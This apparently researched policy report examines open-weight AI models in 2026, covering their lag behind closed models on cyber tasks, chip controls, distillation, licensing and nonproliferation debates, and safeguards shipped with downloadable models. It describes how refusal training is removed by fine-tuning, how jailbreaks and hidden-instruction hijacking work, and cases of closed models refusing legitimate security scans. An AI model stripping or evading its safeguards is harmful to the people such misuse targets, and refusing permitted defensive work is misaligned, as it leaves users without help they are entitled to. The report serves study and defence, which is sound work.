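The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got similar results. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on cybersecurity and one from December overall.

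Epoch AI puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, but most of the difference from AISI's result may come from how the months are counted. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, used an index that combines many tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores and warn that some are based on only a few tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Six to seven months is roughly the time from those two releases to mid-October, when Lee and Barry published. Counting only to late August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, gives four to six months.

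Both ways of counting the lag are useful. The lag at release shows how quickly open developers catch up, while the lag on a later date shows the age of the capabilities anyone can download that day. This second lag grows until someone publishes a better open model.

A test of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, seemed to show a much wider gap. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested the model on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32% for progress towards working exploits, while Shen (2026) reports an average of 76% for the leading American models. Those models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

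These figures measure gaps in score, not in time. The comparison was with the newest American models, which had made an unusually large jump in April. An open model only a few months behind can score far lower if such a jump happened in those months. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. One success might be luck, and Mythos Preview had three. Still, the same test can make Kimi K3 look far behind or only three months behind, depending on whether one compares scores or the dates when each model first completed the attack.

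The choice of test also affects how large the gap between models appears. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that every benchmark is a product of its era. If a test is too easy, old and new models both get nearly full marks, and if it is too hard, any model short of the frontier scores close to zero. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open models, but the model solved none of the tasks in the harder set.

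The Kimi K3 result was also out of date a month later, when Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54% at developing exploits. However, a company's own test may be more favourable than a government's.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
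| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

For cybersecurity, a lag of four to seven months is a reasonable working estimate. AISI warns against applying its result to other capabilities, and nothing in the table measures biology, where a long delay might matter most. The lag could also change. AISI said its July result did not predict whether open models would match the April jump, and GLM-5.3 came close within about four months.

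### What each restriction can stop

Developers and governments already had several restrictions in place when these lags were measured, and nobody knows how short the lags would be without them. Analysts therefore have to judge what each restriction adds by looking at whom it can stop.

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, which makes it harder to build the enormous computing clusters used to train the best models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

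The falling cost of a fixed capability gives a rough idea of how much time such a handicap is worth. Suppose a developer has c times less computing power than the leader, and the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. The developer can then match the leader's present model after

log c / log g years

If g is six, a sevenfold handicap delays the developer by about 13 months and a tenfold handicap by about 15. Each doubling of the handicap adds less than five months, so tighter controls gain less and less time. The calculation assumes that the developer learns new methods as soon as the leader does and that its computing power doesn't grow. Slower learning would lengthen the delay, and growing computing power would shorten it.

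Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The lag may not be due to chip controls, since American companies also had a head start and more money. Chip controls also don't stop small groups. Toner notes that they cannot prevent someone from putting eight chips in a basement, which may be enough to run a model that somebody else has trained.

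Protecting the weights of closed models stops thieves, including foreign intelligence services and dishonest employees. A thief who copies the weights gets the full capability at once without paying for training, so one theft can eliminate the adaptation buffer. But nobody needs to steal a model when a free one is just as good, so for cyber capabilities, keeping a particular set of weights secret seems to lose most of its value after four to seven months. Developers therefore have to protect each new model in turn.

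Rivals can also learn from a closed model without stealing it, by collecting its answers and training their own model to imitate them. This is called distillation. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai built GLM-5.2 partly by distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. GPT-5.5 had been public for less than eight weeks when GLM-5.2 came out, so if the researchers are right, Z.ai distilled it quickly. Companies can limit distillation by banning accounts that collect answers in bulk, but they would have to catch those accounts within weeks for the bans to do much good.

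How much time preventing distillation would gain depends on how much distillation contributes to rival models. In April 2026 the White House described models made by unauthorised distillation as cheap imitations that do well on selected tests but don't match the original's full performance. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be why Kimi K3 is weak at developing exploits. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that the White House's view was right until a few months earlier but no longer always holds, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. If Lebovic is right, a distilled model can become a serious rival, so preventing distillation matters more than the White House's description implies. Prevention could still only slow down a developer that can train good models on its own.

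Staged release can delay ordinary users' access to a capability, but it can't stop other developers from building models that have it. Fasano and colleagues count about five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and their analysis of GLM-5.3. Anthropic's restriction kept comparable tools from ordinary attackers for roughly that long, and Anthropic could not have extended that period alone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's two-week delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models best at exploiting flaws. A company can keep a registration rule for as long as it wants, but the rule only works while no downloadable model can do the same work.

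### Governments step in during 2026

Licensing would require developers to get a government's permission before releasing powerful models. The United States moved towards this in June 2026. An executive order set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

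The department's action showed that a government can stop a company within its jurisdiction almost immediately. On 16 June, while Anthropic's models were unavailable, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI, the American government's testing body, finished assessing that model three weeks later, on 8 July. It found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, so the withdrawal still had some effect on the spread of the most dangerous capabilities. But a licensing system that covers only one country's developers can restrict a capability only until a developer elsewhere matches it.

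The European Union's power comes from the size of its market. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). These powers give companies with many European customers a strong reason to cooperate, but developers with no European business have much less reason to. The Commission also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

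Limits on publishing weights would close off the fastest way capabilities spread, but they need the cooperation of whichever country has the best open-model developers, currently China. Aspen Digital reports that six of the seven best open models in early July 2026 were Chinese, so an American ban on open weights would leave most of them available.

In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would make licensing simpler for open-source exports. The draft would therefore leave GLM-5.3 available. The effect on later models would depend on how often officials refuse licences. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely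 exportable.

Even if the United States and China both prohibited their developers from publishing models above some level of ability, the prohibition would slowly lose its effect. If the cost of training falls sixfold each year, a model that only these two countries can afford to train today would be within reach of developers in many others in two or three years. That is much longer than any delay seen so far. The prohibition would also be expensive for legitimate users. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. That is twice what OpenAI handled for outside developers at the end of March.

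### The case for nonproliferation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known case for strict nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In Toner's summary of this line of thought, advanced AI could make it much easier to release an engineered virus or disable critical infrastructure, and some terrorists would certainly try. Society has no reliable way to stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions of people. On this view, the only safe course is to keep such models away from terrorists.

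When one group is enough to cause a catastrophe, wide access can turn a small risk from each group into a likely disaster. Suppose that each group with a dangerous model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 1% if ten groups have the model and 63% if a thousand do. These figures are invented, and real groups differ greatly.

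Hendrycks and his co-authors propose three kinds of protection. Compute security means tracking advanced chips to keep them from dangerous groups. Information security means protecting the weights of models that people could misuse. AI safeguards are technical measures that make a model less likely to help with an attack. These three measures are meant to stop terrorists and criminals rather than to keep America ahead of China, since the paper deals separately with the race between the great powers to build superintelligence.

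Toner agrees about the danger but rejects strict nonproliferation as the answer. To work indefinitely, the measures would have to restrict access to a fixed capability whose cost keeps falling. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly object that inspecting the data centres where companies train models is practical while only a few are large enough, but becomes less so as training gets cheaper. Enforcement then has to become more intrusive to achieve the same result, and people with bad intentions can ignore a licensing rule that honest developers obey. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that restrictions would leave the market to a few companies, where a flaw in one model could affect many products.

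Their charge that nonproliferation rests on a single barrier is only partly fair, because the proposal has three. A thief who gets past information security, for example, would still need chips to run a large model. But the barriers can fail together. When a capable developer publishes its weights, information security no longer protects them, and users can remove the safeguards. Only chip controls remain, and they weaken as people need fewer chips.

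The objection about rising enforcement costs is strongest against a permanent ban. Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want something more modest, such as delaying open releases of new capabilities by a year or two. She does not object to a delay that gives defenders time to prepare. But a year or two is longer than the lags of four to seven months measured for cyber capabilities in 2026, so even this delay would need stronger measures than those now in place, and almost certainly China's agreement.

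It is already too late to stop some AI capabilities from spreading. Lawfare reports that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, no longer believes that governments can keep powerful hacking capabilities in the hands of well-meaning users, and is telling organisations to prepare. This assessment concerns capabilities that have already spread, so delaying the next level of capability, or a biological capability that has not yet spread, may still be useful.

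### Liberty and sovereignty

A permanent ban on a fixed capability also threatens civil liberties. If a dangerous model will eventually run on a gaming computer, a government that wants to prevent anyone from using it has to know what people do on their own computers. Toner notes that some people concerned about AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term solution. She suggests that those who do not want such surveillance should make that clear.

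One reply is that chips could enforce some rules without revealing everything else their owners do. Toner finds early research on this interesting but does not claim that it works. Another reply is that controls on the most advanced models need not affect ordinary people, since they apply to data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips. This is a good answer for frontier targets, but it does not help with fixed-capability targets, where the number of people a government has to watch keeps growing.

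The sovereignty objection to restrictions is that they let one government control other countries' access to AI. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June, customers in other countries lost access for 19 days, and their own governments had no part in the decision. A country that builds its hospitals or tax system around a closed foreign model has to accept that risk, which an open-weight model avoids. If the United States restricts both chips and open weights, other countries become more dependent on a few American companies.

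Supporters of restriction can reply that open models do not make a country fully independent either. Aspen Digital lists concerns about censorship, supply chains and spying when users put sensitive information into Chinese models. Running a model on one's own machines reduces the risk of spying but does not remove censorship that the developer trained into it. Restrictions could also be narrower and cover only the open models with the most dangerous abilities. That might work for biology, where a developer can leave some specialised knowledge out of a model. It is harder for hacking, because finding flaws in software is closely related to writing and repairing it.

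Both objections leave open what to do about AI systems that might escape human control. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people, where societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous new tools. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to machines more capable than people. Limits on who can build the most advanced models would target the frontier, so the falling cost of older capabilities would not defeat them in the same way.

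## Safeguards in downloadable models

No current restriction stops developers from publishing a model's weights, but they can build safeguards into the model first. Other safeguards work only while the developer runs the model.

Safeguards such as screening requests and answers with a second program, monitoring for misuse and banning customers do not survive a download. Publishing a model also makes mistakes harder to correct. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published four months later and cannot withdraw. People download it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site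 for sharing models.

UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests that a developer who finds a fault in an open model can at least publish a safer replacement. Ordinary users may well switch to it, even if attackers don't.

Developers can ship four safeguards with a downloadable model. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests, keep dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist later modification, or supply a filter alongside it.

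### Training a model to refuse

A language model first learns from a large amount of text. The developer then trains it further, rewarding it for declining harmful requests. Every copy of the weights includes the effect of this training. But the training mostly changes how the model uses its knowledge rather than removing that knowledge, so a small amount of further training can reverse it.

OpenAI removed the safeguards from gpt-oss-120b as part of a test before release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that refusals fell to almost zero while the model did as well as before on general tests. Most attackers don't have to remove safeguards themselves. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face offers thousands of open models with their safeguards already removed,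 including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss.

The problem extends beyond a few badly protected models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) modified 21 fairly small open models, five of which had additional defences, and got every one to comply with harmful requests while keeping most of its ability. A firm can also weaken or remove a model's safeguards without noticing when it trains the model on the firm's own harmless documents.

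Even in an unmodified model, refusals depend heavily on how the user words the request. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), US government testers downloaded the model, ran it on their own servers, and gave it 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

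The testers then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks to develop working exploits for known browser flaws, without saying that they meant any harm. It never refused, although each task could run to 300 turns. Security researchers also write exploits, to find out how serious a flaw is, so the task doesn't reveal the user's intentions. A model that refuses only when someone admits to a crime will help any criminal who leaves that out. Refusing all exploit work would stop more criminals but would also deprive defenders of a useful tool. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend against a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

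GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. It tested the American models with their developers' external filters switched on and GLM-5.2 without any, since people who run GLM-5.2 themselves would have no filters unless they added them. This fairly compares what users encounter in practice, but it does not show how much of the American models' advantage would remain if their developers published the weights.

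The Next Web also reports an evaluation by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI's result looks worse for GLM-5.2 than CAISI's, perhaps because SaferAI's tasks were less like CAISI's openly malicious requests than like its exploit tasks. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on misuse because it tested only what people could get from the model by prompting it, and did not test copies with the refusals removed.

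### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learns about a subject, an attacker can't recover hidden knowledge of it and has to teach the model instead. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes open models safer. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they left out text about dual-use biology, which is useful for medicine but could also help someone make a weapon.

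To find that text, they had another AI model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. They flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms, which left more than 90% of documents unflagged. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then pick out the harmless documents among those flagged. It added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. In the main phase of training, however, they skipped the classifier and left out every flagged document, about 8% of the total. Casper and colleagues point out that this removed many harmless documents.

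Measuring what the models didn't know was harder. The standard multiple-choice test uses questions that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

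O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, as an attacker might. They trained them for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Ordinary training on encyclopedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid the safeguards the researchers had added to other models for comparison.

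Resistance to 10,000 steps is still not much protection. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can run it can run a longer one for little more money. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good training material would be harder. The creators of the biology test and its accompanying documents reported spending over $200,000 on their whole project, and dangerous material might be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute. But nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

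The filtered models also had no protection against users who supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented this. But none of the defences the researchers tried worked against someone who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

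How much this weakness matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can search for the right paper could often use it without the model's help. But a novice may need help to understand the paper or combine it with others. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model without knowledge of a field, but with a search tool, can match a model with that knowledge on complex tasks. The weakness also helps honest users, since a virologist can give a filtered model the papers she is working on.

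OpenAI had less success with filtering. It reused filters from an earlier model to remove hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data, roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the result did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. Halving the text on a subject still leaves a model plenty to learn from, so this is weak evidence against removing nearly all of it. But gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering. Filtering is promising but will remain unproven for large, capable models, which matter most, until someone repeats the experiment on one.

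Filtering training data seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. To explain a laboratory technique, a model needs specific facts that appear in only a small share of its training documents, but it can be abusive or comply with criminal requests without any rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful behaviour. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can separate the hacking knowledge that attackers need from what defenders need.

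### Training against later modification

Some developers try to make safeguards harder to remove by simulating an attack during training. They repeatedly modify the model as an attacker might, then adjust it so that the modification works less well. Others use methods such as circuit breaking to make harmful knowledge harder to reach. Both approaches start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material, so they cost much less than training a new model.

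The inventors of these methods often report that their defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers tested the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Examples and steps are different units, but the pattern suggests that inventors tend to test their defences against attacks that are too weak. *TamperBench* provides further evidence, as Hossain and colleagues overcame the defences in all five defended models even though they used the weights that the inventors had published.

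According to Casper and colleagues, safeguards that survive several rounds of retraining usually reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. Developers then have to choose between a safeguard that attackers can remove and a model that fewer people want to use.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried training a model on false information about dangerous biology, hoping this would be harder to reverse than a lack of knowledge. It worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the model's score on the biology test. They suspect the false documents made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

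### Filters that come with the model

A developer can also publish a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs. In 2026, the French AI company Mistral released one called Shieldstral, which screens text and images against rules the user writes in ordinary language. Such a filter does not reduce the model's ability, but it can block harmless requests by mistake and takes some computing power to run.

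Anyone running the model can leave the filter out. UK AISI still considers such filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and for companies that build products on open models. For example, a company that offers a homework helper to children has reason to keep the filter on, because parents will blame the company if something goes wrong.

The same incentive applies to protection against hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document to make a user's AI agent work against the user. Users have no reason to remove this safeguard, because it protects them. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also withstood automated searches for new attacks longer than other open models did, though not as long as the American closed models.

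### Testing a model as an attacker would change it

In mid-2025 OpenAI had to decide whether gpt-oss-120b was safe enough to publish. Developers of earlier open models had estimated the danger by measuring how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI objected that this tests only the released version, and a determined attacker will use a modified one. So they trained gpt-oss towards misuse themselves and measured how capable it became.

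They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a similar model from scratch. After removing the model's refusals, they trained one version, which had access to a web browser, on biology problems and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could raise the model to what OpenAI calls High capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. High capability in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

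OpenAI compared the modified model with o3, a closed model it had already judged below High. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. In outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web access. The modified model scored below o3 on the hacking puzzles, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did without the hostile training, so OpenAI also considered the marginal risk small.

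OpenAI probably had better training methods than almost any attacker, so its failure to reach High is good evidence that a less capable attacker could not have done so at the time. The evidence is weaker on how far below the threshold gpt-oss remained. METR (2025), a nonprofit that reviewed OpenAI's method, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them, so METR could not check how close gpt-oss had come.

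METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. It adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations and at least partly addressed the six most urgent. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the model. It also did not consider actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology company could retrain the model for legitimate research and publish the result, and someone else could then misuse it.

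Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that better software around gpt-oss might have raised its scores. Most of their tests also used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so the scores don't measure how much the model would help in a real attack. The team did not give other open models the same hostile training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. The largest limitation is that the team tested the model once, before release, while attackers can apply methods invented years later to the same weights.

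Another problem with comparing each new model with existing ones is that a series of small increases in capability can cross a dangerous threshold even though each release passes the test. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk. Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying on a "moving target" without external oversight. METR did provide some outside scrutiny but had no say in the decision.

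Despite these flaws, the test was much more informative than a refusal rate. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. When Casper and colleagues published their survey in March 2026, they knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported hostile training before release.

### Partial release and tracing copies

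Developers can also learn about a model's risks by giving people limited access before publishing the weights. Z.ai used its two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3 to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios. A longer trial with outside users could reveal kinds of misuse the developer had not thought of.

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give users part of a model, or a restricted copy of it, in the meantime. The developer could publish most of the model and keep the rest on its servers, so that nobody could use it without connecting to them. This slows the model down, because the two parts have to exchange data for every piece of text they produce. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing part, especially if it is small. The developer could instead make the model run only on approved chips, which many users would not have, or encrypt it so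 that it works only on inputs the developer has also encrypted. Current encryption methods can do this for models with tens of millions of parameters, but gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

Researchers can try to trace a model after its release. Developers can build a hidden marker, or watermark, into the weights, and statistical tests can help show whether one model derives from another. UK AISI compares these methods to fingerprints, which help investigators even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving them. The methods could help a site such as Hugging Face identify modified copies that break its rules, but they don't stop anyone from running such a copy in private.

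These are among the 16 unsolved technical problems in the survey. Another is how to check the thousands of modified models that people share, since testing even one thoroughly means trying many kinds of attack. With enough training on enough data, an attacker can undo any safeguard, so developers can realistically aim only to make this harder. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers can ever make it hard enough to hinder attackers meaningfully.

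### Prevention, harm reduction or reassurance

Whether a safeguard protects anyone depends on whether the user wants to get around it.

| Safeguard | If people use the model as published | If someone is willing to modify it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stops many openly harmful requests | Little effect |
| Data filtering | Removes knowledge unless the user supplies it | Strong resistance in small models, unknown in large ones |
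| Training against modification | Can suppress harmful answers | A short delay |
| Filter supplied with the model | Catches accidents and casual misuse | No effect |

Data filtering comes closest to prevention, because the published model lacks part of the dangerous capability. It suits biology better than hacking. It works only if developers apply it before training, when they may not yet know which knowledge will prove dangerous. A test like OpenAI's can also serve as prevention if the developer is willing to withhold the model after a bad result.

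Filters supplied with a model are a form of harm reduction. They make ordinary use safer, mostly for people who want the protection, while leaving the capability available. Refusal training does the same for people who use the model as published, and may also deter someone acting on impulse.

Against a determined attacker, refusal training resembles low-tar cigarettes, which reassured smokers without protecting them. If it barely reduces the harm from such attackers, the break-even increase is close to zero. A developer who publishes a more dangerous model because it refuses well in tests would do more harm than one who lacked the safeguard and withheld the model. Training a model to resist modification carries a similar risk as long as developers rely on test results from the method's inventors.

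Wallace and colleagues do not expect current safeguards to be enough. They think even small open models may eventually reach High capability. They call for better ways to prevent harmful retraining and more investment in technologies that make society resilient to attacks using such models.

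## Defences for capabilities that have spread

Once people can download a capable model and remove its safeguards, further protection has to come from outside the model, for example from patched software or vaccine stockpiles. Many of these defences take months or years to build, so whether they are ready in time depends on how early work starts and how fast the capability spreads.

### The adaptation buffer

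Toner's adaptation buffer is the time to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads. It begins when people can clearly forecast what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, which may be before any model can do it, and ends when the capability becomes widely available.

Delaying open releases gives defenders more time before a capability spreads, and better forecasting lets them start preparing sooner. One way to improve forecasts is to run trials that measure how much a model helps novices with work relevant to biological weapons. Forecasting doesn't restrict legitimate users, but it only helps if somebody acts on the forecast.

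The same buffer can be long enough for one organisation and too short for another. Suppose the buffer lasts B months, and a defence takes D months to protect an organisation, counted from the decision to start. If D is greater than B, the organisation is exposed for D − B months. A browser maker that releases fixes every few weeks needs little warning, while a hospital that has to replace a scanner to remove old software may need years.

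Toner suggests using the time for more than fighting bad AI with good AI. For cybersecurity, she would teach infrastructure operators what attacks to expect and help them change their practices. She also wants developers to build new AI capabilities into widely used defensive software before attackers have them, and governments to plan for recovery from a major attack.

She warns that all this might not be enough. She does not "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Even a single threat could arrive too soon, or infrastructure operators could find the necessary changes too hard. The buffer can also close without a new release if someone discovers a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking.

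### Project Glasswing

Software security provided a large-scale test of the idea in 2026. Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, began with about 50 organisations and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

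Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws (those of high or critical severity). Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model.

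Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which volunteers maintain. Repairs to these projects were much slower.

| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

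The 530 flaws include some that Anthropic reported without a human check, because maintainers had asked for them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

If the rest of the model's findings prove as accurate as the checked sample, there are nearly 3,900 serious flaws to repair. Even if all 75 patches came in the six weeks after the announcement, patching the remaining flaws at that pace would take about six years. The pace was likely to rise, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public and many had only just received their reports. Companies repairing their own code were already much faster, with business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patching more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using a weaker model.

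The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the small number of patches suspicious and objected, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without releasing the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, and six outside firms had done most of the checking. But without the details, the public could not judge how much the programme had improved security.

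The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts the repair rate at about 6%, based on 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws of all severities. These figures come from Anthropic's dashboard and were also reproduced by Openwall (2026), a site for open-source security. For serious flaws alone, the rate was 14%. The Alliance also calculates that maintainers had patched less than 1% of everything Glasswing found, but this is misleading because it compares repairs in open-source projects with a total that includes flaws in the partners' own products. Mozilla alone had repaired 271 flaws, so most of Mozilla's repairs cannot be among the 97.

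On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools. Only about 200 organisations had access. Repairs to widely used software also protect organisations without access, but they don't protect software that those organisations wrote themselves.

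Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. On 22 June, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations.

### The head start ends

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights about two weeks later. This was about 20 weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement and less than three months after Anthropic's forecast. An organisation that planned around the early end of that forecast would have expected to have until December.

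On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. In Anthropic's report of 29 September, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, and benefits from this comparison. The exact percentages matter little because attackers can remove the model's safeguards.

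The release also helped defenders. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai had used the model to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. Closed models sometimes refuse such work. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a case in which the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged a software team's request to scan its own program. An open model gives defenders outside programmes like Glasswing a tool that won't refuse these requests, but attackers get the same tool.

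### From a repair to a protected computer

After a maintainer writes a fix, the developer has to ship it and users have to install it. In the meantime, attackers can use the changed code to find the flaw. The time between publishing a fix and getting it to users is called the patch gap.

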